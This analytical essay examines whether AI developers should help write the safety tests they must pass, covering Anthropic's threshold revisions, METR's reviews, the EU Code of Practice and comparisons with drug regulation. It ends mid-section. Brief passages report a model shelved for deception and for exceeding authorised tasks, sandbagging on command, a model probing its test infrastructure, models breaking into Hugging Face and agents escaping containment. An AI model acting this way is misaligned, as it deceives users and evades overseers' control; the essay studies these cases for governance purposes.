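When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it added a clause that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to remain more protective than that developer.

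*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces a similar clause through successive versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework. In 2023, the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version widened it to cover any rival that had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

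There is a sensible argument for such clauses. Once an unprotected model is on the market, criminals can use it, so a careful company's restraint protects fewer people. But each developer decides for itself whether a rival's protections are comparable. If several developers have such a clause, the least careful one can lower the requirements for all of them. OpenAI's duty to announce an adjustment would at least let outsiders know about it.

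### How Anthropic changed its thresholds

Anthropic publishes a log of changes to its policy, so its revisions are unusually easy to follow. In October 2024 it reviewed the policy's first year and reported several shortfalls. One round of evaluations had finished three days late. Some evaluations had left out basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. The company judged the risk minimal in every case.

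The missing elicitation was the more serious fault, and Anthropic said it had begun to track such gaps. It responded to the late evaluations by extending the permitted interval from three months to six, arguing that this would prevent rushed work. That is plausible, but a company under an outside standard would have had to persuade someone else to accept the change.

The thresholds for AI research changed the most. They concern how far Anthropic's models speed up the development of better models.

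| Date | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Set two separate thresholds: a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and one that could dramatically accelerate progress |
| 10 February 2026 | Determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the first, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective |
| 24 February 2026 | Replaced both with a single threshold: AI that compresses two years of progress into one |
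| 2 April 2026 | Specified that this means a doubling in the pace of AI capabilities, not in researchers' productivity |
| 8 July 2026 | Put into effect a version under which the threshold is also met if Anthropic expects such a doubling |
| 10 November 2026 | Said that it had met the threshold |

In its February rewrite, Anthropic removed a threshold two weeks after saying that crossing it was hard to rule out. Crossing it would have required the company to make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. Anthropic also dropped language implying that it would pause development if it couldn't keep risks acceptably low. The change weakened the standard by the definition used here, because a model that could replace junior researchers no longer triggers any requirement unless progress also doubles.

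Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's rewrite of its policy at first but came to view it more favourably. Anthropic kept the protections it already had and began publishing regular risk reports, which can also cover models it uses only internally. Williams and Freund also take seriously Anthropic's argument that the old policy discouraged honesty, because a company that has to pause or buy very expensive security when it declares a threshold crossed has a strong reason not to declare it.

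The clarification in April made a large difference in practice, as some arithmetic by Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, helps to show. (Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.) Better software is only one source of progress, alongside more computing power for training. If AI speeds up only the software, then software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the necessary increase in researchers' speed is roughly the square of that:

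$$(2\text{ to }3)^2 = 4\text{ to }9$$

Doubling researchers' productivity is therefore much easier than doubling progress. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times faster at their work, so the company would probably have crossed the threshold much earlier under the reading it ruled out. Anthropic says the edit didn't significantly change the policy, and the policy's original wording, about two years of progress in one, does fit doubled progress better than doubled productivity.

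By contrast, the words "observe or expect" in the July version mean that a company can flag an acceleration sooner, because expectations count too. Benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened, so a company that waits for them will act late.

Anthropic then wrote, in a 10 November amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale, that it had met that rule's threshold on the basis of future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that this model alone did not appear to meet the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website, and the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic means or how much acceleration it expects.

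The declaration is some evidence that a company can apply its own threshold honestly, but it would be stronger evidence if it had had greater consequences for Anthropic. Under the current policy, Anthropic has to pursue goals from its safety roadmap, such as recording critical development work and having AI look for suspicious behaviour by staff and models, but it doesn't have to pause. A company that is selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose such a fact. Nobody can know whether Anthropic would have made the same declaration under the 2024 rules.

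### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments, on different terms and with different results. In an October 2025 pilot, METR (2025) found the company's redactions justified on balance. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. METR could criticize the report's argument because it had seen material that the public had not.

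Anthropic had the right to veto publication of another review that October, or to redact any part of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. However, their review was lightweight and based only on the company's internal report.

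The November review went much deeper. From August to October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic, who studied internal data and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR didn't test the unreleased models itself.

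In its public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report gave a central estimate slightly below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version also said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

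The public sentence was true by 0.03, far less than the uncertainty in any such estimate. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

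A rule like E14's, which judges a drug by the upper bound instead of the central estimate, would have settled the matter. The limit was two and the central estimate was 1.97, so almost any honestly calculated upper bound would have exceeded the limit. Anthropic's policy has no comparable rule, so the company could decide how to describe a borderline result.

METR also made its own estimate for October. It judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or three times as fast. On Anthropic's version of a composite benchmark, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

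Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, since faster rivals could increase the danger, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would say the same. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and say where redactions mattered, but it acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement more than they should.

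Anthropic deserves credit for giving METR access that few companies in any industry would volunteer. But Anthropic chose whether to grant that access, could refuse individual requests, and controlled what METR could publish. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publication have already begun to threaten these evaluators' independence.

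### When developers acted against their own interests

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's head of safety said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised.

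OpenAI had written the standard, run the tests and interpreted the results, and it still decided against itself. This counts heavily against the view that self-set standards are only for show, especially since the decision was expensive when rivals were releasing new models. There are two reasons for caution. First, a deceptive model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI's commercial interest was closer to the public's than it would be for a model that is useful to customers but can sometimes help terrorists. Second, OpenAI was under heavy public and political pressure that month. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

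Anthropic reported in August that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on its contractors' conversations with them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious thing in the report. Anthropic disclosed the failure itself, and someone testing the public product could not have found it. But the failure lasted eleven months while the company was checking its own compliance.

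OpenAI says joint tests with CAISI and AISI have also helped improve its systems. Government testers looked for weaknesses and OpenAI fixed them, so both sides benefited when a system failed a test.

### Funding, access, thresholds and self-grading

Developer funding alone explains little of what went wrong. OpenAI paid for both FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, and the second was an improvement that anyone could inspect. The trouble with FrontierMath came from the terms of the funding, which gave OpenAI ownership of the problems, access to the answers and control over when the public learned of the arrangement. METR took no fee and still couldn't publish most of its best evidence.

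A developer with access to the test can distort the result without intending to, because the problems may end up in its training data or it may publish its luckiest score. An evaluator with access to the developer, however, can find what the public version leaves out, as METR did. The developers in these cases had a good deal of access to the tests but gave evaluators only limited access.

The evidence against developers is clearest on thresholds. Anthropic redefined a threshold while its models were approaching it, and both companies gave themselves an exception that applies if rivals are careless. Anthropic also made one threshold more sensitive, so the changes didn't all favour the company. In each case, though, the developer could rewrite a rule it had to meet.

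Self-grading has the most mixed record. It led to the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, but also to a public answer of "not yet" when the private figure was 1.97. These cases can't show how often self-grading fails, because outsiders know only about failures that a developer disclosed or an evaluator was allowed to describe.

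## How much did developers shape the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI?

Developers commented on the Code and influenced it at several points, but independent experts wrote the text, and developers lost some arguments they cared about. By contrast, company experts and regulators draft ICH guidelines together. The Code is still the closest AI parallel to an ICH guideline, because the companies spent most of a year arguing with its drafters over one common set of rules for testing.

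The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models. It presumes such a risk in any model whose training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The Act requires these developers to evaluate their models and reduce the risks, but gives little detail on how. The Code's safety chapter describes one way to meet these requirements. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it isn't conclusive proof that a developer has complied with the Act.

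### Who wrote the Code

The European Commission appointed 13 experts to lead the drafting, which began in September 2024. Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, selected them partly for their independence, including a lack of financial interests. The experts chaired four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical protections, and governance. Nine of them wrote the safety chapter.

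About 1,000 people from companies, universities and campaign groups could comment. An opening consultation drew 427 submissions, and a survey on the first draft drew 354. Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, as did representatives of the member states. In March 2025, the European Commission said the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build on other firms' models.

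The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that the Code was adequate, a decision on which developers had no vote.

After many of the rules in the second draft, the chairs explained what they had changed and why, and sometimes which group had asked for the change. ICH procedure doesn't require such explanations. The final chapter has none, so it's much harder to find out why the text changed after December 2024.

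### Which risks developers must assess

The second draft put "large-scale, illegal discrimination" on the list of risks that every signatory had to assess. By the third draft it had moved to an optional list, as CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out. (Privacy was already optional in the second draft.)

The final chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, has four compulsory risks:

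- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of important decision-makers

Discrimination is now only one of the examples developers consider when looking for further risks. This is looser, because a developer that decides discrimination isn't a systemic risk doesn't have to test for it. The Act's separate rules on high-risk uses of AI may cover some cases, but the EU has postponed the main rules until December 2027, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

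The change to a narrower list of systemic risks coincided with lobbying, but no published document traces it to a developer's request. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta had attacked the second draft as "regulatory overreach". CDT, however, attributes the narrower list to a reading of the Act under which a risk is systemic only if a model's most advanced capabilities cause it. The chairs later described that link between systemic risk and the most advanced capabilities as the core of the Act's definition.

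Microsoft's *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) asked for the assessment of harmful manipulation to become optional. It argued that manipulation depends largely on the product built around a model, and that another part of the AI Act already bans manipulative techniques. The final text kept manipulation on the list of risks that developers must assess.

Microsoft sent that paper to Germany's economics ministry on 8 April 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register. Member states had their own meetings with the chairs, so a developer could lobby them through a government as well as directly.

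### When outsiders must evaluate a model

The first draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", as quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The draft listed the AI Office and outside evaluators as possible testers.

The second draft required outside assessment for only "a subset of the systemic risks". Outsiders had to assess a risk only if the developer either couldn't show that its model added nothing to the risk from models already on the EU market or lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. A developer that searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor could rely on its own staff.

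The chairs' notes do link a loosening of this rule to developers. Providers had told the chairs that outside evaluators were still few, that their work could be unnecessary and onerous, and that the rule might become a system of official approval before release. Other participants wanted strict, compulsory testing. The chairs said they had revised the rule to address both sets of concerns. They also made clear that a developer could reject an assessor's recommendations if it explained why.

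But the third draft made it harder for developers to exempt themselves from outside assessment, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Microsoft then asked the drafters to encourage outside assessment instead of requiring it, and to do so only when a model posed additional risks, the developer lacked expertise and a qualified assessor was available. The European think tank interface wanted outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a developer had searched for an assessor for four weeks and failed to find one.

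The final text is closer to interface's position. Outsiders must evaluate the model for each systemic risk unless one of two exemptions applies:

1. The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the harm to come about, the new model must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin, and there must be no other known reason to expect materially more risk.
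2. The developer can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days. It then has to take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

This is stricter than the second draft, mainly because a developer can no longer decide for itself what evidence is sufficient. It must also know the reference model well, which will usually mean using one of its own models. However, the final text drops the separate requirement to bring in outsiders when the developer lacks in-house expertise.

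The first exemption could still let many models skip outside evaluation. A model on sale before the Code was published can serve as the reference even if no outsider has evaluated it, provided the developer has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Developers may also disregard "minor increases" in capability that don't materially raise the risk. The text doesn't clearly prohibit using a model that skipped outside evaluation as the reference for the next one, so after several small increases, the newest model could be much more capable than the last one an outsider evaluated.

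Outside evaluators do get better terms under the Code than in recent cases. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations, far longer than AISI and Apollo Research had for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Elicitation must at least match what the relevant attackers could manage. For independent research after release, a developer may normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days, whereas the second draft had suggested 60 days.

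### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Both versions let developers write their own risk tiers, levels of capability or danger that require stronger protections. But under the second draft, developers were to use, where possible, a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories" for the tiers, and to follow any AI Office guidance on them, including on what level of risk was unacceptable.

The corresponding part of the final text contains neither provision. Signatories "define appropriate systemic risk tiers" themselves and justify them to the AI Office. The tiers must be measurable and refer to capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. Signatories must also include a safety margin for problems such as poor elicitation.

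This is looser about who decides. The published drafting notes don't explain why the AI Office lost its role, and Microsoft's list of complaints about the third draft doesn't mention the issue, so there is no basis for attributing the change to a developer.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers must fix their limits in advance. That helps, but the deadline for confirming the framework can be as late as two weeks before release, when developers will already have seen many of the model's scores. They can also revise their tiers later if they record how and why. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but gives no figure, so the margin may not settle borderline cases the way a fixed rule like E14's would.

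### What the changes add up to

The table also lists a change to the assessment requirements. For each model, the third draft required an early assessment of whether the developer's plans were adequate. Microsoft called this premature because the developer would have to submit it before training had finished. The final text instead asks developers to assess their whole framework at least once a year after a model's release.

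| Change | Direction | Link to developers |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination leaves the compulsory list | Looser | Coincides with lobbying |
| Manipulation stays on the list | Neutral | Microsoft asked for the opposite |
| First to second draft: outside evaluation only for some risks | Looser | Chairs cite developers' concerns |
| Second draft to final text: narrower exemptions from outside evaluation | Stricter | Microsoft asked for the opposite |
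| AI Office guidance on unacceptable risk disappears | Looser | None published |
| Less time to delay outsiders' findings | Stricter | None published |
| No separate adequacy assessment for each model | Slightly looser | Matches Microsoft's request, but no reason published |

Only one change that loosened the Code has a documented link to developers, and the drafters later reversed part of it. Developers probably had more influence than this suggests, since most of what they said in workshops and private papers isn't public.

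Developers also had influence before the drafting started. The Ada Lovelace Institute observed that the third draft drew largely on companies' existing safety practices. Under the final Code, each developer writes a framework, defines tiers of capability and attaches protections to them, which is roughly what Anthropic had been doing since 2023. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described this kind of agenda-setting, though starting from the only frameworks anyone had tried may also have been sensible.

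### The complaint about privileged access

In April 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published an investigation based on interviews and lobbying papers. According to Euronews (2025), the groups concluded that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting and had weakened the rules on advanced AI. The European Writers' Council, which took part in the process, made a similar complaint in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025).

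Other critics focused on the Commission. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, describes a planned complaint to the European Ombudsman about conflicts of interest at consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, wrote in June that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access as the process neared its end. Access would have been particularly useful then, because the chairs published no further draft between March and July.

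According to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025), members of the European Parliament accused the drafters of "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" the law that Parliament had agreed. Along with developers, the US government also pushed for a looser text, writing to the Commission to oppose the Code.

The chairs wrote in their closing statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that they used feedback from developers, civil society and independent experts and had to make difficult trade-offs. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, called the Code "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. Neither statement answers the complaint about access, and Virkkunen's somewhat supports it.

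Developers had extra access through the separate workshops, which the chairs themselves listed among the features of the process. There is a reasonable case for this access, because the chairs assumed that only 5–15 companies would have to follow the safety rules, and those companies know most about whether a test is feasible. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some participants praised the process as inclusive but found the pace and technical detail a barrier.

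### Who signed, and who interprets the text

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it wouldn't sign, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the list. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that it does.

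Microsoft signed the code even though the final text did not adopt two of its main requests on safety. This is modest evidence that a developer will accept a rule it opposed, at least when the alternative is to prove on its own that it complies with the law.

The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. The taskforce could be important because the Code relies heavily on words such as "appropriate", "adequate" and "state-of-the-art". As with Appia's specifications, much depends on who decides what these words mean. An official chairs the discussion, as in an ICH working group, but the members are the companies that have to follow the rules. The chairs of the drafting process wanted formal reviews, perhaps every two years, with independent experts taking part.

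### What the Commission can now enforce

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, require access to a model, evaluate it and order changes. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can also restrict a model's sale and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for any company with turnover above €500 million.

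The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, including additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, describes the regulator's approach before August as very cooperative. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

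The European Commission says it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, so officials will often be checking developers against tiers the developers set for themselves. Officials can still object that a tier isn't appropriate, but they have no common scale to compare it with.

The AI Office is also short of staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when its enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Code's chairs had called for 100 in the office's AI safety unit. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. After OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company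 blog post.

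## How far does the comparison with drug testing hold?

The comparison holds well for the conflict of interest, but much less well for the safeguards against it. Drug companies, like AI developers, know their products best and lose money when a test goes badly. But drug regulators can refuse to approve a drug, have decades of company data on file, and often find out when a test has missed something. Governments without these advantages take a bigger risk when they write standards with developers.

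### What the two fields share

In both fields the company holds the data and runs most of the tests. A drug company pays for its own rat studies and heart-rhythm (QT) studies and sends the regulator a report, much as an AI developer reports its own evaluations. The company also suffers most of the harm from a false alarm, while a missed hazard mostly harms the public.

Several governments want common methods for AI, as they did for drugs in 1990. NAAIMES, the network of government AI institutes, has ten members, including the United States, Japan and the EU, where the ICH began. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that by the end of 2025 the members had agreed that evaluators should decide in advance what a test is for, describe their elicitation and give uncertainty estimates. They had not settled how flexible a reporting template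 should be, or which measures to prioritise when time is short. ICH working groups start with much more agreement. They can argue about whether an animal study should last nine months or twelve because they already agree on what it measures.

Wanting a common standard is a modest reason to let developers help write it, because a developer that has to satisfy several governments can see where their tests conflict.

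### Who can refuse

American drug regulators owe much of their power to a disaster. In 1937 a company sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide after its own laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not the toxicity. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. As *Certified Safe* (2024) recounts, Congress then required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The FDA had only 60 days to refuse a drug, until Congress extended the limit to 180 days in 1962.

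This power affects ICH negotiations even when nobody mentions it. If a working group can't agree, each regulator keeps its own rules, and companies still have to meet them to sell their drugs. The FDA could therefore refuse to drop the mouse study from S1B and still get a compromise. If negotiations over an American AI test fail, developers go back to their own frameworks, so they have little reason to accept a standard that requires much more than they already do.

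Federal review of frontier models is voluntary under Executive Order 14409. California, New York and Illinois have binding laws, but AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which is different from a power to refuse a model's release.

The federal government has also shown that it can take a model off the market with export controls. Londoño (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* that this is worse in some ways than an "FDA for AI", which he also opposes. The FDA has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate privately over a decision for which the government had offered only verbal evidence. The government can punish a developer this way without giving developers a standard to meet.

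Rules without a statute behind them are also easy to change. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, reports that Trump postponed an earlier version of the order on the day he was due to sign it. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks had each just spoken to him. The leaked draft gave the government 90 days with a model before launch, while the order he signed in June allows up to 30. Two of the three men run companies that develop frontier models, though it isn't clear that the conversations caused the cut.

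The case for co-drafting is weaker without a regulator that can refuse approval. Even if developers more readily follow a voluntary standard they helped write, any of them can keep it weak by threatening to stop following it.

The EU has been closer to the drug regulators' position since August 2026. *Certified Safe* suggests how joint drafting could work if the regulator had an even stronger power, modelled on aircraft certification. While a model is in training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model meets each one. This would let developers help design the tests without deciding what the tests had to show.

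### Who understands the product

The FDA has requested $7.2 billion for 2027, about 720 times CAISI's $10 million. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the FDA's budget also covers food, medical devices and much else. The FDA has staffing problems too. Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s CDER, CBER Continue Hiring Staff, But More Continue To Leave* reports that recruitment at its drug centres has not kept up with departures.

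Experience may matter more than money. The FDA could check industry's proposals on doses and QT studies against hundreds of past studies in its own files. AI testers have no comparable archive. Building one is hard because, as Nguyen and colleagues note, companies grant access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements, for one release at a time.

Public bodies can still learn about frontier models, so it isn't inevitable that only developers understand them. By December 2025, AISI had spent two years testing in areas such as cyber security, biology and safeguards, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). By Görgen's account, CAISI had nominally carried out 40 evaluations of unreleased models by May 2026. But AISI is a research organisation and can't keep a model off the market.

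AI companies have never had some of the knowledge needed to write these standards. Virologists know which laboratory steps most beginners fail at, and machine-learning engineers usually don't. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) warns that people often call AI evaluations "standards", a word that implies consensus among experts in the subject. The paper argues that this moves authority from those experts to AI experts. GPT-4 passed the bar exam, for instance, but that didn't show it could do a lawyer's job.

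The knowledge gap is a reason to consult developers, but it weakens the case for letting them help draft the standards, because an inexperienced public body can't easily check their advice.

### Would anyone notice a bad test?

Doctors reported deaths from the sulfanilamide elixir about a month after it went on sale. Other harms take much longer to emerge, and a small rise in a common cancer may never be detected. But a popular drug at least has many patients. If a million of them take it for a year and none has a particular side effect, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3 in a million for the yearly risk.

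There are far fewer frontier models. Suppose that developers release 20 of them and none contributes to a catastrophe. Even if the models are independent and equally risky, the 95% upper bound on the risk from each one is

$$1-0.05^{1/20} \approx 14\%$$

The real situation is worse, because the next model will probably be more capable than the previous 20. The lack of an attack may also just mean that nobody capable of one has tried. And if an epidemic is the first clear sign of a missed capability, the correction will come too late.

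Near misses provide some feedback. LawAI (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents within a few weeks last summer. These incidents help check tests of hacking and loss of control, but are of little use for checking tests of biological weapons risk. Safeguard evaluations get more feedback, because outsiders keep trying to get past the safeguards of released models. Londoño points out that the claim that someone had got around Fable 5's safeguards came from another private company.

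A lenient drug guideline can lead to withdrawals that are expensive for the companies that helped write it, whereas a lenient biology test for AI might cost developers nothing for years. This is probably the most important difference for dangerous-capability evaluations, and it weakens the case for letting developers help draft the standards.

### Speed

The revision of the ICH's S1B guideline took 11 years, while Hassabis would update AI tests perhaps every quarter. ICH expert groups mostly meet twice a year, so a test that needs quarterly updates could become obsolete between two meetings.

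But the ICH spent much of its time on two-year rat studies, whereas testers can run many AI evaluations within days and repeat them on the same model. Validating an AI test could therefore be much faster, though trials with human novices take longer. Negotiation is harder to speed up, particularly if every company has to agree.

AI products also change more than drugs do. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but a developer can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or let it work for longer. NAAIMES members agree that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them, but they don't agree on how to do it.

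The speed of AI development weakens the case for drafting standards by consensus, but it makes regular contact with developers more useful, because they see new abilities in their unreleased models before anyone else does.

### Problems that drug testers don't have

The ICH can publish every detail of a cancer test in rats without making a harmful drug look safer, because publication doesn't change how the rats respond to the drug. But AI test questions can leak into a model's training data, which weakens the case for letting developers write them. In many cases, developers can still safely help design the test method.

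Models may also recognise that they are in a test and behave differently. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that some could deliberately underperform when told to, though CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) notes no evidence at that point of models doing so spontaneously. Others cheat to get a better score. AISI describes a hacking test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to reach the test's own infrastructure, which set off a security alert. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues for AISI, found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

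Developers can inspect a model's internal workings and training history for signs that it is holding back on a test, which outsiders with ordinary access can't do. This strengthens the case for involving developers in the test method. But if only developers can do this, nobody else can check their assurance that the model wasn't holding back.

Secrecy is the other new problem. Drug companies have trade secrets, but their toxicology results rarely help an attacker, while a detailed account of how a model broke into a power grid might. Nguyen and colleagues add that a body with early access to every frontier model would be a major target for spies. They propose publishing ratings, sharing findings confidentially with the developer and classifying the details of dangerous capabilities.

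Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, accepts that officials must withhold details that would help someone carry out a cyberattack. But he argues that an evaluation is supposed to build trust, and that people who can't see the criteria may suspect favouritism whether a model passes or fails. Görgen contrasts intelligence agencies, which classify information by default, with the FDA, whose rules are open to public comment and whose decisions companies can challenge in court.

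Secrecy considerably weakens the case for co-drafting. Public Citizen could object to S1B because the draft was public, and sociologists could later compare the guideline with the test results. Outsiders can't do either with the White House's framework because it is unpublished.

### Is drug regulation the wrong model altogether?

Some critics reject the comparison. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, Sacks says an "FDA for AI" could make America lose its lead, which he put in June at six to nine months. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying one frontier model could slow progress across the whole economy. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, Lyons (2026) expects compulsory vetting to add little security.

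The objection about delay is strong if reviews are slow. A 180-day review, the limit Congress set for drugs in 1962, would use up most or all of the lead Sacks describes. A 30-day review would take at most 11–17% of it, and the delays wouldn't add up from one model to the next, because developers could keep training new models during each review.

Another difference is that regulators approve a drug for specific uses. They can accept a dangerous drug for advanced cancer that they would refuse for hay fever, because they know who will take it and why. A frontier model has too many uses for anyone to weigh its benefits against its risks in the same way. This is a good reason not to copy the whole of drug approval, but it matters less for a dangerous-capability evaluation, which concerns only one kind of harm.

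*Certified Safe* replies to critics that few models are advanced enough to need approval, and that developers build them in similar stages, which gives a regulator natural points to check them. Shibu (2026) reports in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, also wants an approval system like the FDA's. The AI Now Institute (2024) takes a middle position, drawing lessons from the FDA without treating it as a road map. That position seems right for co-drafting, because somebody has to write the tests even if review stays voluntary.

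AI testing can also be compared with car safety testing. The US road safety agency crashes cars itself, publishes the data and sets national standards, as ABC News points out. An AI tester that worked this way could rely on developers much less when writing its tests. But it would still need developers to provide their unreleased models, whereas the road safety agency can buy a car from a dealer.

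## Which procedural protections would carry over to dangerous-capability tests?

Most of the protections from drug testing would carry over to AI, but the rules about evidence probably matter more than the rules about votes. The ICH wrote both E14 and S1B when industry associations had as many votes as regulators, so the voting rules can't explain why E14 was the stronger standard. The evidence requirements are a more likely explanation. E14 required evidence that each study could have detected a harmful drug, while S1B allowed tests on engineered mice before anyone knew how many carcinogens those tests missed. Somebody independent would still have to enforce the evidence rules for AI.

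### Who decides, and who is in the room

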